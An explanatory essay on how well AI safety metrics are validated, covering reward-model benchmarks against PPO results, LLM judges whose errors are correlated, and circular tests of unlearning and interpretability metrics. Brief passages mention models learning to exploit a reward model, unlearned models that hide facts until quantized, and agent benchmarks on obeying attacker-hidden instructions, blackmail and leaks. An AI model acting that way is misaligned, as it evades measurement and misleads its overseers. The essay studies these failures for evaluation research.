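| Starting model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
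| Tulu | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at picking among 16 answers, but training Tulu against it with PPO barely improved Tulu's score. Another reward model, trained on the same data with the same settings but starting from Tulu, raised the score by more than six points. Two of the five recipes appear twice in the full results, and the repeats differ by 0.8 and 1.3 points after PPO, so a gap of almost six points is unlikely to be noise. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should have the same lineage as the model it trains. Sharing a base model is not enough, since Tulu and Llama Instruct both come from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training.

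Across all 17 reward models, the published scores give a Pearson correlation of 0.72 between RewardBench 2 and the PPO results, but three of the 17 are very weak controls trained on flipped preferences. Without them the correlation is −0.72, because the reward models built on Llama score highest on the benchmark and do worst in PPO training. The correlation with best-of-16 also drops, from 0.92 to 0.66. The benchmark can therefore identify a broken reward model, but it can rank competent ones backwards for PPO.

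Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model instead of using the published reward model as it is. The advice makes sense given the lineage effect, but the benchmark doesn't help much in choosing the recipe. Nine competent reward models had both Tulu's lineage and suitable training data. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but their PPO results all fell between 59.5 and 60.7, a range about as large as the differences between repeats.

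The experiment covers only one trained model and one foreign lineage. Each PPO result also comes from the best checkpoint across several settings, so a run that peaked and then collapsed would still look good.

### When the scores are too close together

One explanation for the lineage effect comes from the spread of a reward model's scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a language model very slowly. The relevant quantity is *reward variance*:

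Var = ½ × average of (r(y) − r(y′))²

Here y and y′ are two answers that the language model generates independently for the same prompt, and r is the reward model's score. Variance is low when the answers the language model usually generates get similar scores.

Consider two reward models that both rank four answers perfectly and use the same range of scores:

| Answer, best to worst | Reward model X | Reward model Y |
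|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Suppose a weak language model almost always writes C or D, with equal probability. Its reward variance is about 0.0025 with X and 0.16 with Y. For a stronger model that almost always writes A or B, the variance is about 0.16 with X and 0.0025 with Y. X is therefore better suited to the stronger model and Y to the weaker one, although both get the same score on an accuracy benchmark.

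Razin and colleagues showed that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

Var^(−1/3)

where the variance is an average over the training prompts, measured before training starts. For the weak language model, the variance with X is 64 times smaller, so the minimum time is four times longer. Training follows the slope of the average reward, and low variance makes that slope nearly flat. The proof also shows that the slope can't quickly become steep again. The limit applies both to the reward model's own scores and to the true quality of the answers.

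This result is a lower limit on training time, so it shows that low variance makes training slow, but not that high variance makes it fast. To compare two reward models directly, Razin and colleagues analyzed a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. In this model, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one whose accuracy is at most 2/n, where n is the number of possible answers. A reward model's accuracy is exactly 2/n if it puts the best answer first and orders every other pair wrongly, like the ranking of 10, 1, 2, 3 above.

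In the paper's experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, an imperfect reward model sometimes trained a language model better than the true reward did. But high variance alone doesn't make a reward model good, because one that confidently prefers bad answers also has high variance and will quickly train a language model in the wrong direction.

Low variance in reward scores would fit the Tulu results well. The reward models built on Llama were good at picking among Tulu's answers, so they must have ranked those answers well. If the scores were very close together, best-of-16 would be unaffected because it uses only the order, but PPO would make little progress. Researchers could easily test this explanation by measuring the spread of each reward model's scores on Tulu's answers, after adjusting for differences in scale.

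The gaps between scores can also shrink when the input changes slightly. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, convert the gap between a better and a worse answer into a confidence:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

If a typo in the prompt reduces the gap from 2 to 0.2, confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.55, but the reward model still picks the right answer, so its accuracy is unchanged. Zang and colleagues compare confidence on the same examples before and after ten kinds of change. They reject a reward model if the average drop is statistically significant and larger than a limit the user sets. They report that such drops affect the language models trained with these reward models.

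### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Many newer reward models are language models that write out reasons before choosing between two answers. Lai and colleagues compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The two models were 87.9% and 88.5% accurate on a version of RewardBench 2 split into pairs, and their accuracies were also within a point of each other on HelpSteer3 and PPE's human votes.

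Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B each then served as the reward model for training Qwen3-8B with PPO. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests of science, coding, instruction following and general conversation, but the average score of the model trained with RRM-32B fell sharply on the same tests.

Lai and colleagues' explanation is that RRM-32B often reaches the right verdict for a bad reason. In their illustration, a user writes that a presentation went terribly, and the reward model compares a kind answer with a clinical one. It correctly prefers the kind answer, but its stated reason is that answer's bulleted list. A language model trained on such verdicts could learn to use bulleted lists rather than to be kind.

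To measure this, they had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, prepare a reference explanation for each correct verdict and check whether the reward model's reasons matched it. On RewardBench 2, the reasons failed to match in 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. Their *fidelity score* counts a verdict only if the reasons match too:

fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons)

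This gives 0.885 × 0.633, or 56.0%, for RRM-32B and 70.2% for Qwen3-14B, a clear difference where accuracy showed almost none.

The proposed remedy, also called R-Align, trains the reward model itself by reinforcement learning and rewards it only when both the verdict and the reasons are right. Lai and colleagues compared it with ordinary training, which rewards the verdict alone. Ordinary training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of mismatched reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut mismatched reasons to 29.2%.

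They then used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B, which initially averaged 53.9 on eight tests. The average rose to 59.1 with the original Qwen3-14B as the reward model, 59.4 with the ordinarily trained version and 61.7 with the R-Align version. Almost 90% of R-Align's lead over the original came from two tests of general conversation, WildBench and Arena-Hard, and scores were nearly equal on the other six tests combined.

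Lai and colleagues also report that the fidelity score correlates with training results far better than accuracy does. Their correlations seem to cover seven reward models, RRM-32B and six others, all based on Qwen3. The paper's tables give the training results for those six, so we can recalculate without RRM-32B:

| Pearson correlation with training results | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
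| Accuracy, as published | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity score, as published | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Fidelity score, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The fidelity score is still the better predictor, but most of accuracy's apparent failure is due to one reward model, RRM-32B. Lineage could also have contributed, since RRM-32B came from a different project than the Qwen3 model being trained. Lineage can't explain the differences among the other six reward models, which all share the Qwen3 lineage.

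The fidelity score also depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and checked other reasons against them. It is therefore unsurprising that Gemini has the lowest share of mismatched reasons of any model tested, 1.7% on RewardBench 2. Its checks agreed well with human ones on 53 examples (an F1 of 0.90), but the humans were also comparing against Gemini's references. Even a matching reason may not be the one behind the model's choice, since a reward model could learn to write about kindness while still choosing answers because they have bullet points.

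### Personal preferences and social bias

Most reward model benchmarks assume that one answer is better for everyone. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 pairs of answers in which both are good but only one meets a particular user's needs. The most accurate reward model they tested scored about 76% on its best topic. They also used six reward models to steer a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and had a larger model judge its answers against each user's needs.

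The benchmark's Spearman correlation with those results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier personalized benchmarks. Six reward models are too few to establish that the benchmark is a faithful predictor, as Ma and colleagues call it, because two unrelated rankings of six items reach a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by noting that each accuracy rests on roughly a thousand pairs, but that makes the individual accuracies precise without adding any reward models to the correlation. The reward model that came last on the benchmark, the smallest in the InternLM2 series, came second in both downstream tests.

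A benchmark can also predict one social property but not another. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared 24 models' scores on the original RewardBench with their results on several social tests. RewardBench scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on questions about safety, morality and ethics. Their correlations with avoiding stereotypes were 0.56 for race, 0.52 for religion and −0.37 for gender.

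The negative correlation for gender reflects a difference between two types of model, not a tendency for better reward models to be more sexist. Eleven of the 24 are language models trained directly on preferences, which can also serve as reward models. They cluster near neutral on gender, while the 13 dedicated reward models tend to prefer the stereotype whatever their benchmark score. Among the dedicated models alone, the correlation for gender is a non-significant 0.18. The correlations for race and religion come largely from differences between model families and disappear within families, so choosing the higher-scoring of two reward models from the same family may not reduce either bias.

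Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested only the reward models' preferences and trained no language models with them. Their results therefore show that one benchmark fails to predict another kind of test, which is weaker evidence than a biased trained model would be. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most strongly of the five reward models they studied closely, preferred an irrelevant sentence to a coherent but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. It might therefore favor off-topic answers when used for best-of-N, which is worth testing in practice.

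### Choosing between best-of-N and reinforcement learning

The two downstream standards can conflict so strongly that no benchmark could satisfy both. Among the 14 competent reward models that Malik and colleagues used to train Tulu, the best-of-16 and PPO results have a correlation of −0.54. When two outcomes correlate at ρ, the highest correlation that a single score can have with both at once is

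√((1 + ρ) / 2)

which here is about 0.48. A benchmark with a higher correlation with one of them must have a lower correlation with the other.

The right standard therefore depends on how the developer will use the reward model. For filtering answers from a finished language model, the developer should care about best-of-N performance, and RewardBench 2 is reasonably good evidence of that. A developer who plans to train a model should give much more weight to how the reward model performs in reinforcement learning.

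Best-of-N is an attractive substitute because it is cheap and stable enough to run on 113 reward models. But it applies limited pressure. The distance it moves a language model's answers from their usual distribution, measured by KL divergence, is given by

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Picking the best of 16 answers shifts a model's output distribution by a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats. Reaching 10 nats would take roughly 60,000 answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty or none can move a model much further, to answers it would almost never have written before. A reward model that overrates such answers can pass a best-of-16 test because they rarely appear among the 16.

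Best-of-N can rank reward models almost the same way as PPO and still fail to show that training with one of them makes the language model worse. In Ma and colleagues' results, the two rankings correlate at 0.94. The language model started with an average score of 0.136. Best-of-16 raised it with all six reward models, to between 0.179 and 0.226. PPO raised it to 0.333 with the best reward model but lowered it to 0.077 with the worst, which had produced a small gain under best-of-16.

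Reinforcement learning is also an imperfect standard for judging reward models, because its result depends on the language model and training settings as well as the reward model. A reward model that gives bad results with Tulu may still work with Llama. Developers should therefore use a benchmark to discard clearly broken reward models, then test the rest on the language model they intend to train. They should report the language model's score at the start of training, at its peak and at the end, because a fall after the peak is a sign that the model has learned to exploit the reward model.

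Testing a benchmark's predictions also requires measuring how good the trained model is. Tests with checkable answers cover only some abilities, and a language model acting as judge may share the reward model's mistakes. Higher math scores after training don't show that a model is safer, so a safety evaluation should include the behavior that the reward model is meant to improve, such as refusing dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones.

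## When agreement between metrics misleads

How much support two metrics give each other when they agree depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose two yes-or-no metrics are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, so when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time (81/82). If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree but are still right only 90% of the time.

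Reward model benchmarks can be checked against a trained model's performance, but many safety metrics can only be compared with each other. Even the moderate agreement among sparse autoencoder scores could come from a factor that affects them all, such as density. Two common causes of false agreement are the general capability of the models being scored and the use of language models to label their outputs.

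### Stronger models score better on many tests

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks track capability across dozens of models. They combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the weighted sum that best captures how models differ, and computed its Spearman correlation with each safety benchmark. Among chat models, the correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognizes everyday moral norms, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it avoids common misconceptions. The correlation was negative for resisting jailbreaks (−0.28 to −0.43) and for not flattering the user (−0.67). About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety.

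Even if ETHICS and TruthfulQA had nothing in common except capability, their scores would still correlate at about 0.82 × 0.81, or 0.67. *Partial correlation* removes this part. For two safety scores x and y and a capability score z, it is

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose two safety scores correlate at 0.72 with each other, and at 0.9 and 0.8 with capability. The partial correlation between the scores, holding capability fixed, is zero because its numerator is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8. If the scores' correlations with capability were only 0.5 and 0.4, the partial correlation would be 0.66, and most of the agreement would need another explanation.

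The partial correlation depends on how well z measures capability. Suppose that in the first example the capability score is noisy and correlates at only 0.9 with true capability. Its correlations with the two safety scores would fall to 0.81 and 0.72, and the partial correlation would be 0.34 instead of zero. A poor measure of capability can therefore make two safety metrics that really measure capability appear to share something else.

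### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues applied this method to benchmarks for AI agents. (They are not the Wang and Han who tested unlearning metrics.) They ran up to 22 models from nine developers on four benchmarks. In R-Judge, a model judges whether the record of an agent's actions is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in its data, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few to analyze.

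The capability score was the average of standardized results on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Wang and colleagues ranked the models on every score, removed the part of each safety ranking that capability predicted, and correlated the remainder with three outside outcomes. The table gives these partial correlations with 95% intervals. The intervals come from resampling whole developers, because models from the same developer tend to resemble each other.

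| Safety score | Completing ordinary tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge, harmless records recognized | −0.09 (−0.62 to 0.41) | 0.37 (−0.16 to 0.74) | −0.11 (−0.73 to 0.56) |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 (−0.28 to 0.62) | 0.28 (−0.30 to 0.57) | 0.21 (−0.36 to 0.67) |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 (−0.79 to 0.23) | 0.13 (−0.39 to 0.59) | 0.72 (0.17 to 0.97) |

Only AgentHarm has a clear relationship with any outcome after the adjustment, but its interval runs from a weak correlation to a nearly perfect one. The scores in the other eight results may still carry independent signal, because a study of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation only if it is about 0.62 or stronger. Small panels can also produce strong correlations by chance. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64 on the first seven models but 0.02 on 18.

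Capability probably doesn't explain the 0.72 correlation between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test. It correlated at only 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks, so by itself it could have produced a correlation of at most about 0.08. A more serious concern is that both tests measure compliance with harmful requests and use OpenAI models as graders. When Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm scores with refusal rates graded by Google's Gemini, the partial correlation fell only to 0.67, so the shared grader doesn't seem to explain much of it. But two models had no valid AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would drop to 0.46 and its interval would include zero.

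A benchmark's scoring method also affects how closely its scores track capability. R-Judge's main score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of harmless records that a model recognized as harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. F1 is also flawed because a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

### When safety depends on capability

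Holding capability fixed can also hide real differences in safety. In one simulated task from *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026), an agent handles a building permit. A summary lists every inspection as complete, but the source records show that the fire inspection is still pending. An agent that can't spot the contradiction may approve an unsafe building, even if it has good intentions. Across the 12 agents in the study, the rate of unsafe behavior had a Spearman correlation of −0.85 with the rate of full or partial task completion, so more competent agents were generally safer.

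Suppose two safety tests both measure how well agents notice dangers, and stronger models notice more of them. The partial correlation between the tests, controlling for capability, could be zero, just as it would be for two general knowledge exams labeled as safety tests. The formula can't distinguish these cases because it uses only correlations, which don't show whether capability makes models safer or just better at taking tests. Ren and colleagues describe safety and capability as intertwined, pointing out that more capable systems have fewer accidents but can do more harm if people misuse them.

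Whether to adjust for capability therefore depends on the decision. A developer choosing an agent to handle permits wants the one that makes the fewest dangerous mistakes, even if the reason is general competence. A researcher who claims that a new training method improves safety needs to show a larger safety gain than a larger model would have achieved anyway. For this purpose, comparing the same model with and without the method is better than a statistical adjustment, which requires a good measure of capability.

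### Judges that agree with each other

Many safety scores come from language model judges. Researchers often check a judge by comparing it with another one, but the share of matching labels can be high by chance. Suppose two judges each flag 10 answers out of 100, and 4 of the flagged answers are the same. They agree on those 4 and on the 84 that neither flags, so they agree 88% of the time. Judges that flagged 10% of answers at random would agree 0.1² + 0.9², or 82%, of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

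κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for the agreement two metrics would reach by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two metrics agree on 88% of cases but would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. Kappa doesn't correct for shared mistakes, so two copies of the same bad judge have a kappa of 1.

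Jia and colleagues had four judges label each episode, and most pairs of judges agreed at a rate above 0.85. The judges also agreed at rates of 0.81 to 0.85 with a mechanical check that flags an episode if the agent used a tool forbidden in that scenario. If these rates are simply the share of episodes given the same label, 0.85 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70, since roughly half of the episodes were unsafe. Jia and colleagues conclude that the judges' assessments are generally stable and reliable.

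The judges' agreement with the mechanical check is weaker evidence than it seems. The judges read the full record of each episode, which includes the software's flags, such as "forbidden_tool_called=true". A judge could match the check by repeating the flag. Removing the flags would make the comparison more independent.

The human labels also suggest that the judges share errors. Two people labelled each of 160 episodes and agreed on 80.0%. If they were equally accurate and erred independently, each was right about 89% of the time, since 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.80. The main judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with each person on 78.1% of episodes, which implies an accuracy of about 86% if its errors were also independent. Two judges that accurate, with independent errors, would agree on only about 76% of episodes. The four judges agreed more often than that, which points to shared errors unless the other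 three are nearly perfect. These estimates are rough because people can share errors too, and some episodes may have no clear right answer.

### Counting independent votes

Larger studies have measured shared errors directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Each of the 1,000 pairs already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. He marked each judge's answers as right or wrong and computed the correlation between every two judges' errors, which averaged 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

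n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average error correlation. For nine judges it gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9%. With independent errors, a unanimous answer would almost never have been wrong.

Stronger judges don't necessarily make agreement more reliable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The judges' errors correlated at 0.60, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less than their individual average of 71%. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. On another dataset, the errors of frontier judges from different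 companies correlated at 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models.

Some of the 0.60 correlation may come from mistakes in the dataset. When a reference label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same error. But Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges shared few errors with small open models, with a correlation of 0.07 on the second dataset. Adding five of these weaker judges to a panel of six frontier judges raised the majority vote's accuracy on the safety pairs from 67% to 71%.

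Judges may make the same errors because they had similar safety training. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges new definitions of "unsafe", and the judges mostly kept applying their built-in ones. If a benchmark's definition differs from the usual one, several judges could apply the usual one anyway and agree on the wrong label. Sharing a prompt can have a similar effect. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge 12 versions of the same instructions. Depending on the version, the judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of one model's answers harmful. Two benchmarks that use the same judge and the same wording will share any bias that wording introduces.

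*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending a case to a person when automated evaluators disagree. This is a sensible way to use limited human time, but it would have missed all 29 unanimous errors in Kohli's test. People should also check a random sample of the cases on which the evaluators agree.

LLM judges don't always agree with each other more than they agree with people. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their kappas were 0.56 to 0.75 with the human consensus and 0.51 to 0.70 with each other. How much error judges share depends on the task, so researchers need to measure it for each new use.

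### Human labels and harmless rewrites

Measuring shared error requires human labels for the kind of output the judge will see in practice. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, started with 100 answers, half of them harmful, that people had already labelled. They had a language model rewrite the answers in other styles without changing their content. A person who labelled the story versions from scratch gave the same labels as before, but three of the four judges missed more of the harmful answers:

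| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original | Harmful answers missed, as a story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

The 10-point change for WildGuard is only five of the 50 harmful answers. Still, three judges became more lenient together, so they could all rate a model as safe when it has only switched to telling stories. Rewriting the answers as bullet points changed little. With harmless text before and after each answer, WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original answers, missed every harmful one, while the HarmBench classifier still missed only 12%. A second judge would have been useful here, because the disagreement would have exposed the problem.

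*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on 6,642 human-labelled responses to jailbreaks and harmful requests, and often found them little better than chance. The researchers labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already called harmful, so the sample contains unusually many harmless responses that a judge can mistake for harmful ones. Judges would probably do better on ordinary responses. But because of this selection, the result also suggests that judges tend to make the same mistakes. A judge whose mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's should have caught many of its false alarms.

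A newer judge, Claude Opus 5.5, did better in *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with images. Its safety labels matched human labels on 269 of 300 conversations (89.7%). That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the conversations were safe. If 85% were, a judge that always answered "safe" would match on 85%. The reviewers also rechecked the cases where they and the judge disagreed, but this would not have caught errors they shared with the judge.

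### Separating the property from the method

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two properties by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. Scores for the same property should agree across methods, and they should agree more than scores for different properties measured by the same method.

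Suppose researchers score a group of models for honesty and for refusing harmful requests. A language model judge scores both properties, and so do people. The table below shows three invented sets of results, with each type of correlation averaged:

| Scores compared | Sound metrics | Shared judge bias | Shared capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same property, different methods | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
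| Different properties, both scored by the judge | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Different properties, different methods | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

In the second column of results, the judge's honesty score correlates more strongly with its refusal score (0.75) than with human ratings of honesty (0.35). Both of the judge's scores may reflect something like a polite tone. In the last column, all the scores correlate with one another, even those that measure different properties by different methods. General capability would produce this pattern, but so could a real link between honesty and refusal. The first row shows 0.70 in both the first and last columns, so someone who looked only at that row would miss the difference between them.

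Wang and colleagues expected benchmarks of similar properties to agree more than benchmarks of different ones. AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with the jailbreak test, which measures a similar property, and at 0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, a different property. This matches the expected pattern, but resampling developers gives an interval of 0.00 to 1.10 for the difference between the correlations. They also didn't measure each property by each method, so they can't fully separate the effects of property and method.

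Jia and colleagues report a correlation of −0.85 between unsafe behavior and task completion. Two OpenAI models produced these scores from the same episodes, so the correlation could partly reflect what such judges like or dislike. The study already has human labels that could test this, because people rated both safety and task progress on the same 160 episodes. If the correlation is much weaker in the human labels, the model judges probably explain part of it. Another language model would be a poor substitute for the people, because judges from different companies share so many errors that they barely count as different methods.

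## How validation becomes circular

If a metric and the test used to validate it rely on the same assumption, the metric can pass even when the assumption is false. Similarly, two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes.

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) describes an especially clear case. It studies methods that rate how much each word in a text contributed to a classifier's decision. One method, occlusion, deletes each word separately and uses the change in the classifier's output as that word's rating. One metric for judging such methods makes the same deletions and computes the Spearman correlation between the output changes and the method's ratings. Occlusion scored 1.000 on this metric, and the best of the other methods scored 0.527. Occlusion's perfect score was guaranteed because the metric repeats its calculation.

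The perfect score is no evidence that deleting one word at a time measures importance well. In Zhou and Shah's example, "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", deleting any one of the three positive adjectives leaves the other two, so the classifier's decision doesn't change. Occlusion could therefore rate all three as unimportant.

### Circular and conditional tests

A test of a metric is circular when passing it supports the metric only if we already grant an assumption that the metric depends on. Call that assumption A. To check for circularity, we can compare how likely the metric would be to pass in each case:

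P(pass if A is true) / P(pass if A is false)

If the ratio is close to 1, the metric would probably have passed either way, so passing is no evidence for A. For occlusion, both probabilities are 1.

Validation can also be sound but depend on an assumption. In the unlearning pools, a model counts as knowing the facts if it trained on them, which may be wrong if it trained only briefly. But the metrics don't use that assumption in their scores, and researchers can check it by asking the models about the facts. If the labels are right, a high AUC supports the conclusion that the metric separates models that know the facts from models that don't.

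Whether an experiment is circular depends on what someone concludes from it. A test on synthetic activations can show that a score works when concepts are directions that add up. Citing the test as evidence that the score works on a real model is circular, because it assumes that the model's concepts also add up this way, which may not be true.

### Letting a metric choose its test cases

*OpenUnlearning* stress-tests a metric only on models that the metric itself scores as unlearned, because that is the result a developer needs to trust. This is a sensible way to examine one metric, but each metric's cut-off selects different models.

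Comparing metrics on these different samples means trusting each metric to pick the right cases for its own test. Suppose 50 of 100 models have really forgotten the facts, and the other 50 hide them until someone quantizes the model:

| | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Models that forgot, scored as unlearned | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Models that hide the facts, scored as unlearned | 15 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
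| Verdicts that quantization overturns | 15 of 60 (25%) | 1 of 11 (9%) |

Metric B looks more robust, but it wrongly rejects 40 of the 50 successful models. The robustness score doesn't count those errors. The AUC may not reveal them either, because the pools contain no models that went through unlearning.

Lee and colleagues kept this filter when they tested the Unlearning Depth Score, for which the best cut-off between the pools was 0.77. They also list the best version of each of eight unlearning methods, chosen without using the Depth Score, and only two score above 0.77. The 150 models in the robustness test include many other versions, but these results suggest that a large share of the 150 never counted toward the Depth Score's result. Many of the models excluded under the Depth Score probably passed the filter under ROUGE. If those models were hiding knowledge, ROUGE should score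 lower, but the published scores don't show how much of the gap between the two metrics would remain if both were tested on the same models.

Researchers could break the circle by testing every metric on the same models, such as all those that keep 80% of their utility. They could then have people read each model's answers after quantization and check which models had recovered the facts. For each metric, they should report the share of "unlearned" verdicts that proved wrong and the share of successful models it rejected.

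### Defining a metric by its reference

The Depth Score raises another problem because the
metric and its test both use resemblance to a retain model as the sign of missing knowledge. A score of 1 means that patching in the unlearned model's hidden states does as much damage as patching in the retain model's. Lee and colleagues tested the score on pools in which the models without the knowledge had never trained on the forget set, just like the retain model.

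Some of the supporting evidence follows directly from the score's definition. Lee and colleagues checked that the score tracks how much of the forget set a model never saw. It rose from about 0 for the full model, through two values in between, to 1 for a model that saw none of the set. But the definition fixes both endpoints, so only the two middle values could have come out wrong. The model that scored 1 is the retain model compared with itself, and the full model must score about 0 because patching its own states back in changes nothing.

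Sharing a reference doesn't guarantee success, though. CKA also compares each model with the retain model, and it separated the pools poorly.

The version of the score that leaves out the retain model ranked the 150 unlearned models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.994. The formula helps explain why. For one fact, the Depth Score divides each layer's damage by the retain model's damage, then weights the result by the retain model's damage, so the two steps cancel:

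Σ D_ret × (D_unl / D_ret) / Σ D_ret = Σ D_unl / Σ D_ret

This holds when no ratio reaches the limits of 0 or 1. The denominator is then the same for every unlearned model, so removing it can't change how the models rank on a given fact. The limits, the choice of layers and the weight given to each fact can still change the overall ranking, but a high correlation was to be expected.

The 0.994 is useful to a developer who has no retain model and wants to rank unlearned models, but it doesn't show that the ranking is correct. Both versions patch the same hidden states into the same full model, so they would share any error this step introduces. Also, nobody knows the true state of the 150 models.

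A better test would use a model that certainly has the knowledge but stores it differently. Researchers could reorder the numbers in the full model's hidden states and rearrange its weights to match. The altered model would give exactly the same answers as the original, but the original couldn't use its hidden states, so the Depth Score would probably be close to 1, indicating complete erasure. Unlearning is unlikely to cause so large a change, so a fairer test would reorder only a few of the numbers at a time and record when the score starts to fail. Lee and colleagues argue that the full model's later layers can correct for shifted states, and this test would measure how large a shift those layers can correct.

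### Building test data from the metric's theory

Researchers build synthetic activations as sums of sparse features, and sparse autoencoders rely on the theory that real activations have the same structure. If real models store some concepts differently, a metric can still do well on the synthetic data. Sparse probing's good results on that data therefore support its use on real models only if the theory is right.

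Bad results are more informative than good ones. The data met every assumption behind sparse autoencoders, so when SCR ranked a perfect sparse autoencoder below 11 trained ones, the cause can't have been concepts that don't combine by addition. In general, a shared assumption makes a test easier to pass, so a metric that fails anyway probably has a real problem.

Researchers could learn more by breaking the assumption gradually. For example, a feature's direction could turn as the feature gets stronger, by 5 degrees in one dataset and 10 in the next. The generator would still record when each feature was present, so researchers could compute F1 against the true answers. If a benchmark score stopped tracking F1 after a small turn, users would need to find out how much directions turn in real models before trusting that score.

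The networks in InterpBench have a similar limitation. Gupta and colleagues trained them until swapping activations between inputs affected the output only through the intended circuit. Many circuit-discovery methods also swap activations. Training could therefore leave in place a component that matters only under some other intervention, and a discovery method could miss that component and still get a perfect score. These networks do contain such components, since setting activations to zero outside the known circuit changes the output.

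A test using a different intervention would not share this assumption. Researchers could find a circuit by swapping activations, then use it to predict what the network will do when they set particular components to zero. If the predictions fail, the circuit at best describes how the network responds to swaps.

### Judging a model with a similar model

Wen and colleagues treated the preferences of a "gold" reward model as correct when testing other reward models built from the same base model and data. If all the models overrate long answers, the test won't count this as a mistake.

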